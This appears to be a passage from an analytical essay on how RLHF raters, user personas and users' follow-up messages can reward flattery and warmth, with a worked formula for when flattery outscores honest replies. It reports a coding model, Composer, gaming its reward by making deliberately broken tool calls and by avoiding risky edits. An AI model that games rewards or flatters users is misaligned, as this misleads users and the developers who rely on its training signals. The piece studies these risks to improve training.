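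The comparisons with human writers also don't test the choice a rater makes in RLHF, which is between two replies from the same model. A better test would ask both strangers and long-term users to choose between a plain reply and a relationship-seeking one with the same content. If the strangers preferred the relationship-seeking reply, separating raters from users would do little to stop the drift towards warmth.

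To keep tone from affecting the rating, a developer could have another model rewrite both replies in the same neutral tone before the rater sees them, much as SciArena strips out formatting. The developer would then have to decide how warm the model should be and train for that separately. Asking the same raters to score warmth and helpfulness on separate scales is simpler, but the halo effect that Müller's team found suggests that one score would affect the other.

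### Judging on the user's behalf

A developer may want raters to judge from the user's point of view, since the product is for the user. Published instructions differ in how fully they ask raters to do this. *Context Does Matter* (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate whether a system's last reply was relevant to the dialogue, but did not ask them to imagine being the user. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors that in borderline cases they should ask which output they would rather get from an assistant helping them with the task. This puts contractors in the user's position but leaves them judging by their own tastes. Numaya's outsiders went further and answered as if they were the user who had held the conversation.

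It is mostly harmless for a rater to imagine the user's needs, and doing so can make ratings more consistent. *Context Does Matter* found that raters agreed more when they knew what the user wanted. This becomes a problem when the rater also imagines the user's tastes and the model has shaped those tastes. Suppose Alice's assistant has reassured her until she no longer cares about her diet, and she now wants to hear that another takeaway is fine. A contractor who conscientiously judges as Alice would will give a higher rating to a reply that says so.

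Let $\lambda$ be the share of the rater's score that copies the user's and $1-\lambda$ the share that is the rater's own. With the scores from the business-plan example, flattery over the long horizon earns

$$0.55(1-\lambda) + 0.65\lambda + 10 \times 0.03\lambda = 0.55 + 0.40\lambda.$$

Flattery earns more than the honest reply's 0.60 when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/8, and more than the fabricated reply's 0.75 when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/2. At $\lambda = 1$ it earns 0.95, the same as when the user did the rating. If the episode ends after one reply, the last term disappears, and $\lambda$ must exceed 1/2 for flattery to beat even the honest reply.

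Human raters probably can't copy users very well, judging by Numaya's outsiders. Some studies in Howcroft's review used other patients in place of the one who had asked the question, and the results were erratic. In Xu's (2024) study, both patients and rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's answers to questions about lupus above the doctors' answers. ChatGPT's lead was larger among patients than among rheumatologists when the answers were in English (1.32 points out of ten against 0.13), but smaller when they were in Chinese (0.18 against 0.48).

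Software may be better at judging what a particular user would like, because it can read that user's whole history. Jin and colleagues, mainly at Meta, had a language model summarise each WildChat user's past conversations into a short description of their preferences, or persona. Their chat model then wrote 64 candidate replies to a request. A reward model scored the candidates using the persona, and training favoured the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. Among 5,000 users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, professional tone and only 4.9% a casual, friendly one, so for most people training with such a persona would discourage chattiness. It would encourage more reassurance for the few who had come to want it constantly.

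In this experiment, training could not reward the chat model for changing users. The histories came from people who had talked to ChatGPT, whereas Jin and colleagues were training a version of Llama, so nothing Llama wrote could alter those records. Training could reward such changes if a company built the personas from conversations with its own model, kept them up to date and went on training. Personas drawn from a user's first few weeks would be safer, as would ones that recorded circumstances ("vegetarian, runs a bakery") and left out tastes. But both kinds would miss some changes of mind that users had for good reasons.

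### Raters who know the model

A contractor who rates the same model every working day for a year gets to know it, even without having a single long relationship with it. They may come to expect sound answers and stop opening the links, or they may tire of the model's habits.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) show that a rater's beliefs about a system affect the ratings. They give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car turns out to be merely decent, that preference may send it over the edge. Their model of the rater is a version of Bradley–Terry,

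$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[A_b(1) - A_b(2)]\big),$$

where $A_b$ measures how good each route looks if the car goes on to drive as the rater believes it will, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the rater picks the better-looking one.

The researchers significantly changed study participants' preferences by priming them with different ideas of what the system could do. They also prove that, in a simple case where the rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained system loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is ten times the misjudgement.

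The researchers suggest that such beliefs may come from past experience with similar systems, but they changed participants' beliefs by priming them, not through months of exposure. The closest parallel in chat is Jones's students, who accepted false claims from an adviser with a good record. A contractor who keeps finding correct answers might become just as trusting. Boredom could have the opposite effect. Kirk's participants gradually came to like the friendlier models less, and a contractor who has read the same sympathetic template five hundred times may start rating it lower.

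The reward model stays fixed during a single training run, so the model gets no credit for any of this. A reply earns no extra reward even if it would make a contractor more trusting months later.

Over repeated rounds, a model's influence on its raters can still shape later models, even if nobody trains a model to cultivate its raters. The first model influences the people who provide the second round of ratings, and the second model trains on what those people now like. Suppose each round makes raters 10% keener on one of the model's habits, and the next model shows the habit 10% more as a result. After ten rounds the habit would be about 2.6 times as strong, since $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$. If familiarity instead made raters 10% less keen each round, the habit would shrink to about a third of its original strength.

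Selection can add to this drift. A developer might run several versions of a model, each with its own team of raters, and build the next generation from whichever version scores best after six months. A version that happens to win over its team then has an advantage, much as Krueger's short-sighted agents learned to cooperate when the researchers copied the most successful ones. If every rater instead reads unlabelled output from every version, a rater who has become lenient favours all the versions about equally, so no version gains an advantage.

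Developers can keep this link weak at little expense. They can bring in new raters for each round and mix in pairs of replies that other people rated a year before. If experienced raters choose differently from newcomers on the same pairs, familiarity has probably changed how they rate. Planting errors in some answers would show whether experienced raters still check for mistakes.

### When the user's next message is the reward

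Some newer training methods skip the hired rater and score a reply by how the user responds to it. The simplest look for particular words in the user's next message. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that treats "thanks" or "continue" as a positive signal and "incorrect" or "redo" as −1. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the next message several times and vote +1, 0 or −1 on the reply before it. The majority vote becomes the reward. They give "thanks, looks good" as an example of a message with strong evaluative content.

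The scoring here is done by a separate judge that has no history with the chat model. But the judge mostly infers the user's mood from the text, so anything that has changed the user can change the score, despite the nominal separation between rater and user.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, does this with real customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, watches how users respond, turns the responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison run on live users, the trained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

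Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began making broken calls on purpose to avoid the penalty on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

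Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when users are real than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done, and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is plausible for code, where Composer's users usually respond within an hour and can see whether the program runs. It is much less plausible for personal advice, because a user whose chatbot has just assured them that they were right to stop speaking to their sister will not report a problem.

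The argument for using these messages is that they contain information outside raters miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers that real users had complained about and had two models revise them, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint worked and asked a stronger model, which couldn't see the complaint, to choose between the two revisions. It chose the working one in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's.

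An AI judge decided which revisions had worked, but on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24, where 1 is perfect). It was far more reliable (0.81) on a second set of answers with planted errors. On that set, the judge that couldn't see the complaint chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. So the problem was real, though milder than the first figures suggest. All the judges were language models, and human raters might do better or worse.

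A developer can use a complaint without making the user's happiness the goal. Jin and colleagues also had the model rewrite an unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original, with no reward for the user's thanks. With simulated users who only pointed out which step of a maths solution looked wrong, this raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

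But complaints can also reflect tastes that the AI has altered. A user might follow up with "Step 3 has an error" or "stop being so negative about my plan", and a model could rewrite its answer to suit either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a filter that might help. They asked a language model whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and kept the 48% that passed. For example, they would drop feedback from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. A request for more agreement should fail the same test, although a model that already tends to agree with users may not judge such requests reliably.

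When the result of a task can be checked, the user's reaction can play a smaller part in the reward. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains agents on tasks with simulated customers and uses each customer's next message as noisy evidence about the steps just before it. Verified completion of the task remains the main objective. The method improved average results for models of two sizes, with the largest gains in telecom support, where the customers' reactions were most informative. When a user wants advice about their sister, the developer has no completed task to verify, so the whole reward would have to come from the user's reaction.
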